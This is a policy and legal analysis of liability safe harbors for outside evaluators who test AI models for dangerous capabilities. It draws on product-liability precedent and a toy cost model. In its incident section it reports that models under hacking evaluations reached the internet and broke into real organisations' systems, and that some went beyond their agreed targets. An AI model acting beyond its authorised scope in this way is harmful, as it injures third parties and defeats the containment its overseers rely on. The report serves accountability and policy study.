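# Safe harbors for AI evaluators who follow published testing standards

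## What evaluators can be sued for, and what a safe harbor does

Before releasing an advanced AI model, the company that built it (the developer) often asks an outside person or organization (the evaluator) to check whether the model can do dangerous things, such as break into computer networks or help someone make a pathogen. The developer then decides, based partly on the evaluator's report, whether to release the model and with which safeguards. Some of these reports will be wrong. A missed capability is a dangerous ability that the model had but the evaluation failed to find, and the mistake may surface years later or never.

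A safe harbor is a rule that protects anyone who meets stated conditions from liability. American securities law, for example, has one for companies that publish forecasts with suitable warnings. Most of the AI safe harbors that legislatures have passed or debated so far protect developers, but one proposal would protect evaluators. An evaluator who had followed a protocol, meaning a published standard for which tests to run and how, would not be liable if the model later turned out to have an ability that the tests missed. This could help because people may refuse to do this work, or do it timidly, if one honest miss could ruin them. But protocols become outdated, and an evaluator who is protected for following one has little reason to do better. Which effect is larger depends a good deal on what people can sue evaluators for and how likely they are to sue.

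### The work of an evaluator

Evaluation contracts vary. OpenAI describes its work with outside laboratories as open-ended testing, in which the outside team uses its own methods to reach a claim about a capability. The subjects for GPT-5 included long-running autonomous work, deception, planning laboratory experiments and offensive hacking. Irregular, an Israeli company of roughly 45 people, mostly tests hacking ability. According to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*, it instructs a model to carry out a cyberattack in a closed-off computer environment, scores the result (or the techniques the model tried, if the task is impossible) and then recommends safeguards. Very few organisations can evaluate models at the highest level. Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* (2026) repeats CNBC's short list of Irregular, the nonprofit METR and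 the public benefit corporation Apollo Research.

The hard part of an evaluator's job is elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do, through prompts, tools, computing budget or further training. A model may fail a task with a poor test set-up (the software, tools and budget it is given for the test) and pass the same task with a good one, so a low score may reflect the model's limits, the tester's work or both. Elicitation also has no natural stopping point. Another week of trying might reveal something that the last ten weeks did not, so somebody has to decide when the search has gone on long enough. Most of the discussion of liability below concerns that decision.

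### A missed capability and a damaging test

An evaluator can cause harm by missing a problem or by running a test that itself does damage. Lawyers would treat both as failures of care, but they differ greatly in how likely anyone is to discover them.

A claim over a missed capability can succeed only if several things happen. The model must have the capability, and someone must later elicit it and use it to hurt somebody. Investigators must trace the injury to that model, and then to a report in which the evaluator said, perhaps honestly, that it had found no sign of the capability. The claimant must then persuade a court that a competent tester would have found it and that the developer would have acted on the finding. Until much of this has happened, a report that missed a capability looks the same as a report on a harmless model. Because test methods improve fast, the evaluator can also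 argue that the technique that exposed the capability did not exist at the time of the test.

Damage from the test itself leaves records, and several cases came to light in 2026. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that models under test had broken into the systems of three real organisations, in six of the 141,006 test runs the company reviewed. The models had been working through hacking exercises in or around an environment that Irregular ran. Anthropic's instructions told them that everything was simulated and that they had no internet access, but they could reach the internet and mistook real systems for part of the exercise. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that one of its models had exploited a real website during an Irregular test, because the made-up target shared its name with a real domain. Meta confirmed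 a similar case that week, and Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* later added Google to the list.

The companies gave different explanations for the incidents. OpenAI attributed its case to a misconfiguration in the testing environment. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said in London that human error and time pressure were behind the incidents, and that the isolation controls "were not set up as they were intended". In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular says that it usually completes an evaluation in 48 to 72 hours and that its background check on the fictional company name missed the real domain. Anthropic described a "misunderstanding" between itself and its partner. It also listed precautions that either side could have taken but did not, such as checking every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs during the tests. A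 claimant could use that list against the developer as much as against the evaluator.

Even these incidents can be hard to observe. The earliest of Anthropic's dated from April, but nobody noticed until late July, when the company went looking after models that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The two victims that Anthropic could reach at first had detected nothing, so an injured company may learn of its injury only from the people it would sue. Irregular estimates that such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually late in a run. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reports that security experts complained that the firm had still not given a total number of incidents. Still, anyone who reads the logs can trace a break-in on a particular day to a particular test, while no comparable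 record exists for an ability that nobody found.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government evaluator, had a different sort of incident in the same weeks. It had deliberately given models internet access to bring the test closer to a real attacker's conditions, and some models went beyond the agreed targets. According to OpenAI, AISI counted 19 such events, two involving an OpenAI model, and contained the activity about an hour after detecting it. Because AISI had chosen to allow the connection rather than misconfigured it, a court would have to ask whether that choice was reasonable.

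That choice affects both kinds of failure. Irregular argues that internet access is sometimes critical for a realistic hacking test, since real attackers have it, and AISI largely agrees. An evaluator who seals the test off completely won't harm third parties but is more likely to miss what the model can do. If courts punish only the damage they can see, evaluators have a reason to run safer and less revealing tests. A safe harbor for missed capabilities alone would strengthen that incentive, because it would remove what little legal pressure there is to find them. A protocol about elicitation also doesn't cover containment, so anyone drafting a safe harbor has to specify which failure it covers.

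### Who could sue

The most obvious plaintiff is the client. A developer that paid for an evaluation could sue for breach of contract or professional negligence if the evaluator did the work badly. Contracts usually limit such claims, and clients also have trouble knowing that they have one. The SC Media commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* asks whether an evaluator that discovers a faulty test set-up three months later could work out which clients' runs had used it.

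Outsiders who relied on the report could also sue, such as an insurer, an investor or a hospital that adopted the model because a respected evaluator had found nothing alarming. They would usually claim negligent misrepresentation. American courts generally let this claim succeed only for people whom the evaluator meant the report to reach, or knew that the client meant it to reach.

The remaining claimant is a stranger who was injured but never read the evaluator's report. If the evaluator missed a capability, the stranger would have to argue that it owed a duty of care to the public at large, although it neither built nor released the model, and courts may well be reluctant to accept this. The argument is far easier if the model broke into the stranger's systems during a test, because the evaluator's own activity did the harm. Computer intrusion statutes might also apply, though they were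 written with human intruders in mind and usually require intent. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) ask in *AI Gone Rogue*, a law firm's alert, whether a company could be liable under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act when the intruder is an autonomous AI agent. California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from pleading that the system acted autonomously. ImmuniWeb, a security company, notes that this leaves open whether the evaluator, the developer or both are liable to the victims of the Irregular tests.

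Lawsuits so far have targeted developers. In late September 2026 a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, under California's anti-hacking and unfair competition laws. The nonprofit did not claim to be a victim, and its founder said he acted after Hugging Face indicated it would not (California Political Review, *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law*, 2026). In November four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). Both suits ask for court orders to change the companies' conduct, and neither names an evaluator as a defendant. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, asked Irregular and the three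 developers then involved whether any of the organisations the models had entered was considering legal action. None of them answered.

### Four strengths of protection

People use "safe harbor" for rules of very different strength, which are easier to compare when applied to the same case. Suppose someone is hurt and sues an evaluator that completed every step of a published protocol but missed a dangerous ability. The evaluator's staff knew of a newer elicitation technique, outside the protocol, that would probably have found it.

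Immunity defeats a claim at the outset. The court considers only whether the evaluator belongs to the protected class and was doing the protected work, not whether the testing was good. The evaluator avoids legal fees as well as damages.

An affirmative defense defeats the claim, but the defendant must prove it. Here the evaluator must show from its records that it completed the protocol. If it does, it wins regardless of what its staff knew about the newer technique. Lawyers call this a compliance defense when the defendant must prove that it conformed to a fixed, published standard.

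A rebuttable presumption is weaker. The court assumes that the evaluator took due care (the level of care that a court requires of a reasonable person or professional), but the claimant may disprove it. A claimant might win by showing that the staff knew of the newer technique and that it was cheap to use. In practice, though, the evaluator and the developer hold nearly all the evidence about how the testing went. If the claimant cannot get the logs, a presumption that looks easy to rebut may protect the evaluator almost as much as immunity would.

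The weakest kind of safe harbor treats compliance only as evidence, which the judge or jury weighs along with everything else, including the newer technique. A defendant can often introduce such evidence anyway, so a statute of this kind may change little, though that depends on its details. California's law on independent AI verification also works through a rule of evidence.

The evaluator in this example has a legal reason to try the newer technique only under the two weaker rules. But the stronger rules provide certainty, which matters a lot to a small organisation deciding whether to accept the work at all.

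### Protection for access

Most of what a search for AI safe harbors turns up is about a different kind of protection from the one this report covers. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) concerns independent researchers who probe released models without an invitation. Developers' terms of service forbid much of that probing, and some researchers had lost their accounts for it without warning. The paper proposes that developers promise not to sue people doing good-faith safety research (a legal safe harbor) and not to suspend their accounts (a technical one). Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief drawn from the same work, reports that none of seven leading developers offered comprehensive protection of this kind.

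HackerOne, a company that connects organisations with security researchers, published a standard safe harbor document for AI research in January 2026. According to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*, an organisation that adopts the document agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, refrain from legal action, relax some of its terms of service, and support researchers if third parties bring claims over authorised work. These commitments cover only systems the organisation owns or controls.

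These protections cover access. They shield the researcher from the developer, but claims over a missed capability or a damaging test could come from clients, readers of the report and strangers. A developer cannot waive a stranger's claim, though under HackerOne's terms it may help the researcher fight one. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) also endorses "safe harbors for third-party evaluators", but it does so under a principle about transparency, because they let outsiders examine systems and publish what they find. That offers little support for protecting an evaluator who missed something.

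There is little evidence that anyone has asked for the latter sort of protection. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US agency, took public comments on how to hold AI systems and their makers accountable. NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), a chapter of the resulting report, records that only a small minority of commenters discussed safe harbors. Some of those commenters opposed them for AI companies. Senator Dick Durbin wanted to resist any exemption for those who develop, deploy or use AI systems, and the advocacy group Global Partners Digital thought liability waivers inappropriate. Others favoured protection for researchers, and perhaps for some auditors, who examine AI systems in good faith.

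The comments about auditors that NTIA quotes are again mostly about access. Mozilla's team working on audit tools asked for safe harbors against retaliation when auditors publish unfavourable results. An academic working group wanted narrow provisions against "undue liability risk or retaliation" for good-faith audits. ACT-IAC, a body of government and technology industry members, came closest to the present question by pairing maximum access for outside auditors with liability waivers. NTIA itself, however, asked whether auditors should be accountable for faulty audits to the public as well as to their clients. The Future Society, a nonprofit, argued that developers, deployers and auditors should share liability, because placing it all on auditors would assume an ability to audit for novel risks that they do not have. It also warned of "liability-washing", in which a company commissions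 an audit to escape its own liability. NTIA recommended further study and took no position.

### An illustrative model

Would protection make evaluators more careful or less? A small model with invented numbers shows why the answer can go either way. An evaluator chooses how many weeks, e, to spend on a model, at $20,000 a week. If the model has a dangerous capability, the chance of missing it is 0.5·exp(−e/10). With no effort at all the evaluator misses half the time, and each extra week removes about a tenth of the chance that remains. If the evaluator has to pay for a miss, it pays $10m. Let q be the chance that the capability exists and that harm from a miss is traced to the evaluator and paid for. The expected total cost is then

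20,000·e + q · 10,000,000 · 0.5·exp(−e/10).

Without a shield, the evaluator keeps working as long as another week saves more in expected damages than it costs. Its effort is therefore e = 10·ln(25q) when q is above 4%, and zero otherwise. With a shield, an evaluator that completes a ten-week protocol owes nothing, and any other evaluator that misses the capability is liable as before. The protocol costs $200,000, and the evaluator either completes it or remains liable, whichever is cheaper.

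| q | Weeks, no shield | Weeks, with shield | Chance of a miss, no shield | Chance of a miss, with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 5% | 2.2 | 10 | 40% | 18% |
| 20% | 16.1 | 10 | 10% | 18% |

At q = 2%, an evaluator that does nothing faces an expected loss of $100,000, so it will not spend $200,000 on the protocol to remove that risk. At 5%, without the safe harbor, the evaluator would work for about two weeks, at an expected cost of about $245,000 including the remaining risk. The protocol is cheaper, so the evaluator increases its effort to ten weeks. At 20%, it would work for sixteen weeks to reduce its legal risk, and the safe harbor lets it stop at ten. The safe harbor raises effort when q is between about 4% and 11%, lowers it above that range, and has no effect below it.

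This is a problem for the proposal, because protection is valuable only in proportion to the threat it removes. For missed capabilities, that threat may be very small, because many conditions must be met before anyone pays damages. If q is only 1% or 2%, evaluators will ignore a voluntary protocol, and any care they take will be for some other reason.

Next, suppose someone invents a better elicitation method, and the chance of a miss falls to 0.5·exp(−e/5). At q = 20%, the unshielded evaluator adopts it. The effort that minimises its expected cost drops to 11.5 weeks, its chance of a miss falls from 10% to 5%, and its expected cost falls from about $522,000 to $330,000. The shielded evaluator already spends only $200,000 and owes no damages, and dropping the protocol for the new method would raise its expected cost to $330,000. So it keeps the protocol, with an 18% chance of a miss. Even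 if the protocol let the new method count towards the ten weeks, which would cut the chance of a miss to about 7%, the evaluator would have no financial reason to learn it.

The best argument for the shield is that it lowers the price of an evaluation. At q = 20%, an evaluator has to charge at least $522,000 to break even without the shield, compared with $200,000 with it. Few organisations can do the job, and some may decline it at the higher price. If they all decline, the evaluation won't happen and won't find any problems.

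### What the model leaves out

Real evaluators care about more than avoiding damages. Many people at METR or AISI presumably took the job because they want dangerous capabilities found, and they would test for weeks even at q = 0. This weakens all the results above, including the bad ones, because such an evaluator would adopt the new method even when protected by a safe harbor.

Reputation ought to work in a similar way, but the evidence from 2026 is not encouraging. Anthropic and OpenAI both said they were still working with Irregular as they investigated. In September, Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* (2026) reported that the firm was seeking money at that valuation and that the affair did not seem to have harmed it. One case proves little, and buyers might judge a firm that missed a capability more harshly than one that let a very capable model loose by accident, but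 only if they heard about the miss.

The incentive also depends on the evaluator's assets, because being sued for more than it can pay gives it no extra reason to work harder. In the model, an evaluator that could pay only $5m of a $10m claim behaves as if q were half as large. With q at 20%, it would work for about nine weeks instead of sixteen, and the shield would now raise its effort slightly. In a real catastrophe, the gap between the claim and what the evaluator could pay would be far wider. Irregular has raised roughly $80m, while according to the plaintiffs in Irreplaceable Education Fund's suit, Anthropic warned investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to underwrite the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

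In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, compared the threat of lawsuits with safety rules set in advance. Lawsuits work better when the people running the risk know more about it than a regulator would. They also tend to cost less to administer, because the courts act only when harm occurs. Rules work better when injurers could not pay for the harm they cause, or would probably escape suit. Both of these reasons for rules apply strongly to AI evaluation. So does the first reason for lawsuits, since the evaluator knows far better than whoever wrote the protocol which tests a particular model needs.

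Shavell concluded that the two should often work together. He thought compliance with the rules should not generally excuse a defendant, because nobody would then do more than the rules required, and some people should. The 20% row of the table illustrates his argument, and the 5% row shows where it weakens. Suppose the capability exists with a probability of 20%, but only one harm in four is traced and compensated, so that q is 5%. The right effort would be 16.1 weeks if every harm counted. The unshielded evaluator does 2.2 weeks and the shielded one does ten, which is still too little but much better. An important difference is that Shavell's safety rules are compulsory, while a safe harbor is optional. At q = 2%, a compulsory ten-week protocol would cut the chance of a miss from 50% to 18%, but the safe harbor would change nothing.

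The model also assumes that the evaluator pays for every traced miss, however careful it was. Courts would more likely apply negligence, under which the evaluator pays only if its effort fell short of due care. If everyone knew that due care meant 16.1 weeks of work, an evaluator facing q = 20% would do exactly that much and owe no damages. At q = 5% it would do only two weeks, because compliance costs about $322,000, while two weeks of work plus the remaining risk costs $245,000.

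But nobody knows what due care in AI testing is. Richard Craswell and John Calfee found in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986) that this kind of uncertainty has two opposing effects. It discourages care because a careless defendant might escape liability, but it also encourages care, sometimes past the sensible level, because each further bit of care lowers the chance of losing in court. The encouragement tends to be stronger when the uncertainty is narrow, and the discouragement when it is wide. The model shows the same pattern at q = 20%. If the court's standard is equally likely to fall anywhere between 12 and 20 weeks, the evaluator does best to work for about 19 weeks. If the range is zero to 32 weeks, the best choice drops to between 14 and 15.

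AI testing looks much more like the wide case, because it has no settled custom and almost no case law. A published protocol could help there just by showing evaluators what the law requires, provided it is set at the right level. If it requires sixteen weeks of testing instead of ten, the evaluator at q = 20% will complete it, but the evaluator at q = 5% will not. In the original version of the model, which has no negligence rule, the evaluator at q = 5% accepts a protocol of up to about twelve weeks and ignores anything longer.

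## Products that met the government's safety standard

A product can meet every applicable government standard and still injure someone. American courts have dealt with such cases for decades, and legislatures have given the companies involved widely varying degrees of protection. These rules protect manufacturers and sellers, so they fit AI developers more naturally than evaluators. But they come from the longest experience anyone has with deciding how much a defendant should gain by following a published standard.

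### The ordinary rule

The usual starting point is section 4 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement Third Torts, Products Liability*, published in 1998. The institute is a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars that summarises the law made by state courts. Under section 4, which covers claims about bad designs and inadequate warnings, a product that violates an applicable safety statute or regulation is defective with respect to the risk the rule addresses. If the product complies, the jury may take that into account but can still find it defective. California's law on independent AI verification uses similar wording.

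A safety standard is relevant only if it addresses the risk that caused the injury. If a heater tips over and starts a fire, a rule about its wiring doesn't matter, whether or not the manufacturer obeyed it.

If a safety standard is a minimum, breaking it proves that something is wrong with a product, but meeting it proves only that the product isn't among the worst. It therefore makes sense to treat a violation as conclusive but not compliance. Federal vehicle law defines its safety standards as minimums, and a manufacturer that complies with them can still be liable under the common law, which judges develop case by case. But if a regulator has set a standard at what it considers the best balance of safety, cost and usefulness, it seems odd to punish a company for meeting it.

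Standards also become outdated, and the companies that must obey them often help to shape them. The textbook chapter *Products Liability* cites industry influence as a reason regulation can be too lax, which leaves lawsuits as the recourse.

Under an exception in the Restatement's commentary, a court may rule that a compliant product is not defective, without sending the question to a jury, if the standard is recent and addresses the specific issue in the case. The court should also be confident that the agency's process was full, fair and thorough and reflected substantial expertise. Compliance deserves little or no weight if someone gave the agency false information or withheld information it needed.

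### Texas's presumption

Texas strengthened the legal protection for manufacturers that comply with federal standards in 2003, after its legislature found that they were losing cases over products that had met every applicable federal standard. Section 82.008 of the state's Civil Practice and Remedies Code, which FindLaw reproduces, creates a rebuttable presumption that the manufacturer or seller is not liable for a product's formula, labelling or design. The defendant must first show that the product complied with mandatory federal standards that applied when it was made and governed the risk that allegedly caused the harm.

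A claimant can defeat the presumption by showing that the standards were inadequate to protect the public from unreasonable risks, or that the manufacturer withheld or misrepresented information relevant to the government's decision that the standards were adequate. A parallel presumption covers products that a federal agency approved before sale. For those products, the withheld or misrepresented information must also have a causal link to the claimant's injury. Neither presumption covers manufacturing flaws, such as a cracked part in a sound design.

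The Texas Supreme Court decided in 2024 how much evidence a claimant needs. Sarah Milburn was riding in the middle of the back row of a 2011 Honda Odyssey. The seat belt hung from the ceiling and had a detachable anchor so that owners could fold the seat away. Nobody had reattached the anchor, so when Milburn buckled the belt, it crossed her chest but not her lap. A pickup truck hit the van, which overturned, and the belt caught her neck and left her quadriplegic. Her lawyers had asked 53 people to fasten an unanchored belt in the same seat, and 50 did it incorrectly. The jury found that Honda had been negligent in designing the van and that the federal standard was inadequate, and set damages at about $37 million.

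The court reversed the judgment in *American Honda Motor Co., Inc. v. Sarah Milburn*. Justice Debra Lehrmann wrote for the majority that whether a design is defective and whether a standard is inadequate are separate questions. Otherwise, proving the defect would also prove the standard inadequate, and the presumption would have no effect. Milburn's experts needed to address the trade-offs that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had weighed when it permitted the belt in 2004, and one of them had not read the standards. Under Lehrmann's opinion, a claimant might still prove a standard inadequate by showing that the agency had ignored or misjudged the risk, or that new technology or injury data had made the standard outdated by the time the company made the product.

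Two justices disagreed. Justice Devine, dissenting in *American Honda Motor Co., Inc. v. Sarah Milburn*, argued that the majority had turned a rebuttable presumption into a conclusive one, because its requirements for rebuttal seemed impossible to satisfy. He thought the jury should decide whether a standard was adequate, since federal standards set only the "bare minimum" for selling a vehicle. He noted that in Utah a claimant can rebut a similar presumption by proving that the product was unreasonably dangerous, which the claimant has to prove anyway. The presumption there is mostly an instruction to the jury to take compliance seriously.

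Lehrmann lists ten other states with presumptions of this kind, and only two of their statutes explain how to rebut the presumption. Oklahoma's matches the Texas text. In Kansas, a claimant must show that a reasonably prudent seller could and would have taken additional precautions, which is much closer to an ordinary negligence case. If a safe harbor for evaluators used the term "rebuttable presumption" without defining the rebuttal, courts would have to choose between protection as weak as Utah's and as strong as Texas's.

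Part of the evidence in Milburn's case closely resembles the problem of missed capabilities. Honda's representative testified that nobody else had complained or sued over the belt, and the court relied on that. One of Milburn's experts replied that nobody knew how many people had buckled it wrongly but were unharmed because they never crashed. Lehrmann accepted this, but said the expert had not explained how it would have changed NHTSA's analysis. Missed capabilities rarely leave a record, so claimants who had to produce a history of similar failures could hardly ever show that a testing protocol was inadequate.

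Even Texas doesn't treat all standards this way. Under a provision on asbestos work, meeting the state's minimum standards is no defense to a claim for damages (Counsel Stack, *Compliance with Standards Not a Defense to Civil Liability*).

### Michigan's immunity for approved drugs

Michigan went further for drugs. A 1995 law made manufacturers and sellers immune from product liability if the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the drug, and the drug and its label complied with the approval when they left the company's control. The immunity did not cover drugs sold after the FDA ordered them off the market. A company also lost it by bribing an FDA official, or by intentionally withholding or misrepresenting information that would have led the agency to refuse or withdraw approval. According to the Michigan Legislature's *Drug Liability Exemption; Eliminate* (2024), an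 analysis by nonpartisan Senate staff, no other state offered drug makers such a blanket defense.

Because of Michigan's immunity for FDA-approved drugs, courts dismissed claims by men there who said that the antipsychotic Risperdal had made them grow breasts. Men elsewhere who made the same claim shared a settlement of hundreds of millions of dollars. The immunity even blocked a $20 million suit by the state's attorney general, who claimed that Merck had defrauded Michigan's Medicaid programme by misrepresenting the safety of its painkiller Vioxx. Vioxx increased the risk of heart attack and stroke, but the court dismissed the suit because the FDA had approved the drug.

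The exception for withheld information seems to have helped very little. Witnesses told the legislature that intentional misrepresentation is hard to prove in a civil case, and that federal agencies are reluctant to pursue it because a conviction would stop the company from selling to Medicare and Medicaid.

Michigan's repeal of the immunity took effect on 13 February 2024. In *AG Nessel Celebrates Bill Signing for Drug Immunity Repeal* (2023), Michigan Attorney General Dana Nessel denied that the bill was about "opening the floodgates of litigation". Opponents had wanted to replace the immunity with a rebuttable presumption that an approved drug was safe. They may have got something close, since a legal note on JD Supra reports that the repeal left in place a rebuttable presumption of non-liability and caps on non-economic damages.

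Supporters of the immunity argued in 1995 that liability was limiting research and holding back newer, safer drugs. The Michigan Legislature's analysis contains no data on whether the immunity led to better drugs or more dangerous ones over the next 28 years. Its only forecast of claims is that the state would see roughly 250 product liability cases a year, of which a small, unknown number might concern drugs. The judges in the cases described here also argued mostly from principle and example rather than from data on safety, innovation or claims.

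Such data would be hard to collect in Michigan. Drug companies run their trials and write their labels for the whole country, and Michigan has about 3% of the population, so immunity there would barely change what a company did. One state's safe harbor might have just as little effect on an evaluator with clients and potential claimants across the country.

### When federal law blocks the claim

A state can repeal an immunity it created, but not one created by Congress, because federal law overrides conflicting state law under a rule called preemption. If preemption applies, a state-law claim fails however strong the evidence of a defect.

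Riegel v. Medtronic (2008) arose after a balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's coronary artery during heart surgery. The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 prohibit states from imposing requirements on a device that differ from, or add to, the federal ones. The Supreme Court held 8–1 that this rules out many ordinary injury claims over devices with premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding form of review. The Congressional Research Service's summary of the decision, *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc*, lists strict liability, breach of implied warranty and negligence in design, testing and labelling among the claims affected.

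The depth of the FDA's review mattered. According to the majority opinion, available on FindLaw, the agency spends an average of 1,200 hours on each application for premarket approval and grants it only if it finds a reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. Most new devices take an easier route, which requires the manufacturer to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already exempt from that review. In 2005, 3,148 devices reached the market by the easier route and 32 by premarket approval. In an earlier case, Medtronic v. Lohr, the Court had found that the easier route did not impose federal requirements on a device, because it assessed equivalence rather than safety.

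A year after *Riegel*, the U.S. Supreme Court allowed a claim over an approved drug in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). A physician assistant had given Diana Levine the antinausea drug Phenergan by "IV-push", which means injecting it directly into a vein. The drug entered an artery and caused gangrene, and doctors amputated her forearm. The FDA-approved label warned about injection into arteries but had no specific warning about IV-push, even though giving the drug through a drip almost eliminates the risk. A Vermont jury awarded Levine $7.4 million against Wyeth, the manufacturer. The trial court reduced the award to reflect an earlier settlement, and the Supreme Court upheld the judgment.

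The two decisions differ partly because Congress wrote a preemption clause for devices and none for prescription drugs. Another difference is that Medtronic needed the FDA's permission for any change that affected the catheter's safety, while Wyeth could strengthen a warning first and seek approval afterwards. Wyeth had learned of the first amputation in 1967, and Levine presented evidence of at least 20 before her own. The Court held that a drug manufacturer is responsible for its label at all times. Wyeth could have avoided liability with clear evidence that the FDA would have rejected a stronger warning, but it had none.

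### Regulators, juries and the passage of time

Justice Antonin Scalia's opinion in Riegel gives a good argument for trusting the regulator. A jury sees the patient whom a device injured, but the patients who benefited are not in court. The FDA has to consider both. It once approved a heart pump for children with failing hearts even though fewer than half of those who used it survived. A jury that heard only about one child's death might well have condemned the pump. Jurors also know the outcome, which makes it harder for them to judge what was reasonable beforehand.

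NHTSA's work on the seat belt supports Scalia's argument too. The agency knew that people could misuse detachable belts, and it considered requiring belts built into the seat. It decided that these were not the best design for every type of seat, partly because of their cost and the loss of cargo space. It then required a key-like tool to prevent people from detaching the anchor by accident, and prohibited detachable belts in outboard positions on folding seats, where the roof or side pillars could hold the belt. The agency seems to have been looking for the best compromise on this point, even if the result is a minimum standard under federal law.

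But this argument weakens as evidence comes in after the agency's decision. The FDA first approved injectable Phenergan in 1955. Wyeth applied to revise the label in 1981, and the agency took 17 years to approve the application. In the meantime, the FDA suggested a different warning about arteries, Wyeth responded with a revised label, and the FDA eventually told Wyeth to keep the old text. The Vermont trial court found no evidence that either the FDA or Wyeth had given "more than passing attention" to the choice between IV-push and a drip, so the label shouldn't be treated as an expert judgment on that choice.

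Supporters of repeal in Michigan argued that lawsuits also inform the FDA about drug effects that had not been established before approval, and gave Risperdal and Vioxx as examples.

Compliance should therefore carry a lot of weight when an expert agency considered the same risk with roughly the information the defendant had, and little when it did not. The Restatement's commentary supports this view by favouring recent standards that address the exact issue. Lehrmann's opinion also supports it in principle, but requires claimants to reconstruct a regulator's reasoning before they can challenge it. A state-of-the-art defense is different because it concerns what anyone could have known or done at the time and doesn't depend on a published standard.

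### From product standards to testing protocols

These cases involve standards for dangerous products rather than for how someone looks for danger, as an AI testing protocol does. A court or legislature could still borrow several conditions from them when deciding how much protection a protocol deserves.

It would matter who wrote the protocol and how. Medtronic's protection followed a long review of one device by an agency that could refuse to approve it. A protocol for all advanced models would involve no such review of any single evaluation. At best it would resemble the seat belt standard, and only if the people who wrote it had comparable expertise and had published their reasons. Evaluators and developers have much of the expertise, but a protocol they wrote for themselves would be open to the objection about industry influence.

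It matters more whether the protocol's authors considered what the evaluator left out than whether the protocol is called a minimum or an optimum. If they knew of an elicitation technique and omitted it because it was very expensive and rarely found anything, an evaluator could reasonably rely on their judgment. But if someone invented the technique a month after the protocol was published, the authors had made no judgment about it. The Texas court faced an easier case, because NHTSA had expressly permitted the detachable belt. The court left open whether the presumption would apply if the standard had neither permitted nor prohibited the design.

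The protocol must also address the risk at issue. In Kia Motors v. Ruiz (2014), which Lehrmann discusses, an air bag failed to deploy in a collision. Kia had met the federal crash-test standard, but the Texas court denied it the presumption. The crash test measured how well an air bag protected people once it had deployed, not how often air bags failed to deploy. Many protocols could have the same gap. A protocol might specify the hacking tasks and how to score them, but assume that the test set-up gets the model to do its best. An evaluator who followed it would have good evidence that the scoring was sound, but none that the model had done its best.

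Evaluators are usually more like Wyeth than Medtronic, because a protocol doesn't stop them from running extra tests. But the developer may control their time, computing budget and access to the model. An evaluator that asked for another week and was refused has a much better excuse than one that never asked, so evaluators should record such requests.

Disclosure is the hardest condition to transfer. In the earlier example, the evaluator's staff knew of a newer technique outside the protocol. If they told nobody, the evaluator might lose its protection under wording like Texas's, because they had withheld information relevant to whether the protocol was adequate. Under wording like Michigan's old exception, the evaluator would probably keep its protection, because the claimant would have to prove that the staff withheld the information intentionally and that the information would have changed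 the decision to approve the protocol.

A court might also doubt that an evaluator withheld information if nobody asked for it. Makers of devices with premarket approval have to tell the FDA about new studies and serious malfunctions, so they break a rule if they stay silent. An evaluator may have no such duty, and its contract with the developer may forbid it to discuss what it learned. A safe harbor with this exception would have to specify whom evaluators must tell about a better technique, set a deadline, and override any contract that prevents the disclosure.

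## Products whose dangers no one could yet discover

A company can also raise the state-of-the-art defense, arguing that it did as well as anyone could have done at the time. This defense seems to avoid the main weakness of a published standard, because the requirement rises as knowledge improves. Lawyers, though, use "state of the art" to mean what the industry customarily does, what was technically and economically feasible, or what anyone could have known at all. A defendant can succeed under one meaning and fail under another, for example when an entire industry ignores a cheap device that everyone has heard of.

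### Tugs without radios

In March 1928 the tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast. Around midnight, in fair weather, they passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered. A gale rose the next day, and each tug lost a barge off New Jersey. The weather bureau had broadcast a forecast of strong winds the evening before, but neither tug received it. The only radio receivers on board belonged to the masters and weren't working. Only one towing line on the coast supplied its tugs with receivers.

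In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, held the tugs' owner liable anyway. Judge Learned Hand accepted that reasonable prudence is usually the same as common prudence. But he wrote that an industry can't set its own test, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

The facts made the case easier than Hand's best-known lines suggest. A suitable receiver was cheap and fairly reliable. Four other tows had taken shelter after a milder forecast that morning, and the master of the *Montrose* testified that he would have taken shelter too if he had heard the evening forecast. The court also had no settled custom to overrule, since only some tugs had receivers. Hand thought that in such a case a court could simply say that those who had the device were right and the others "too slack", so the one line that had equipped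 its tugs helped to make its competitors liable.

### The boat that circled back

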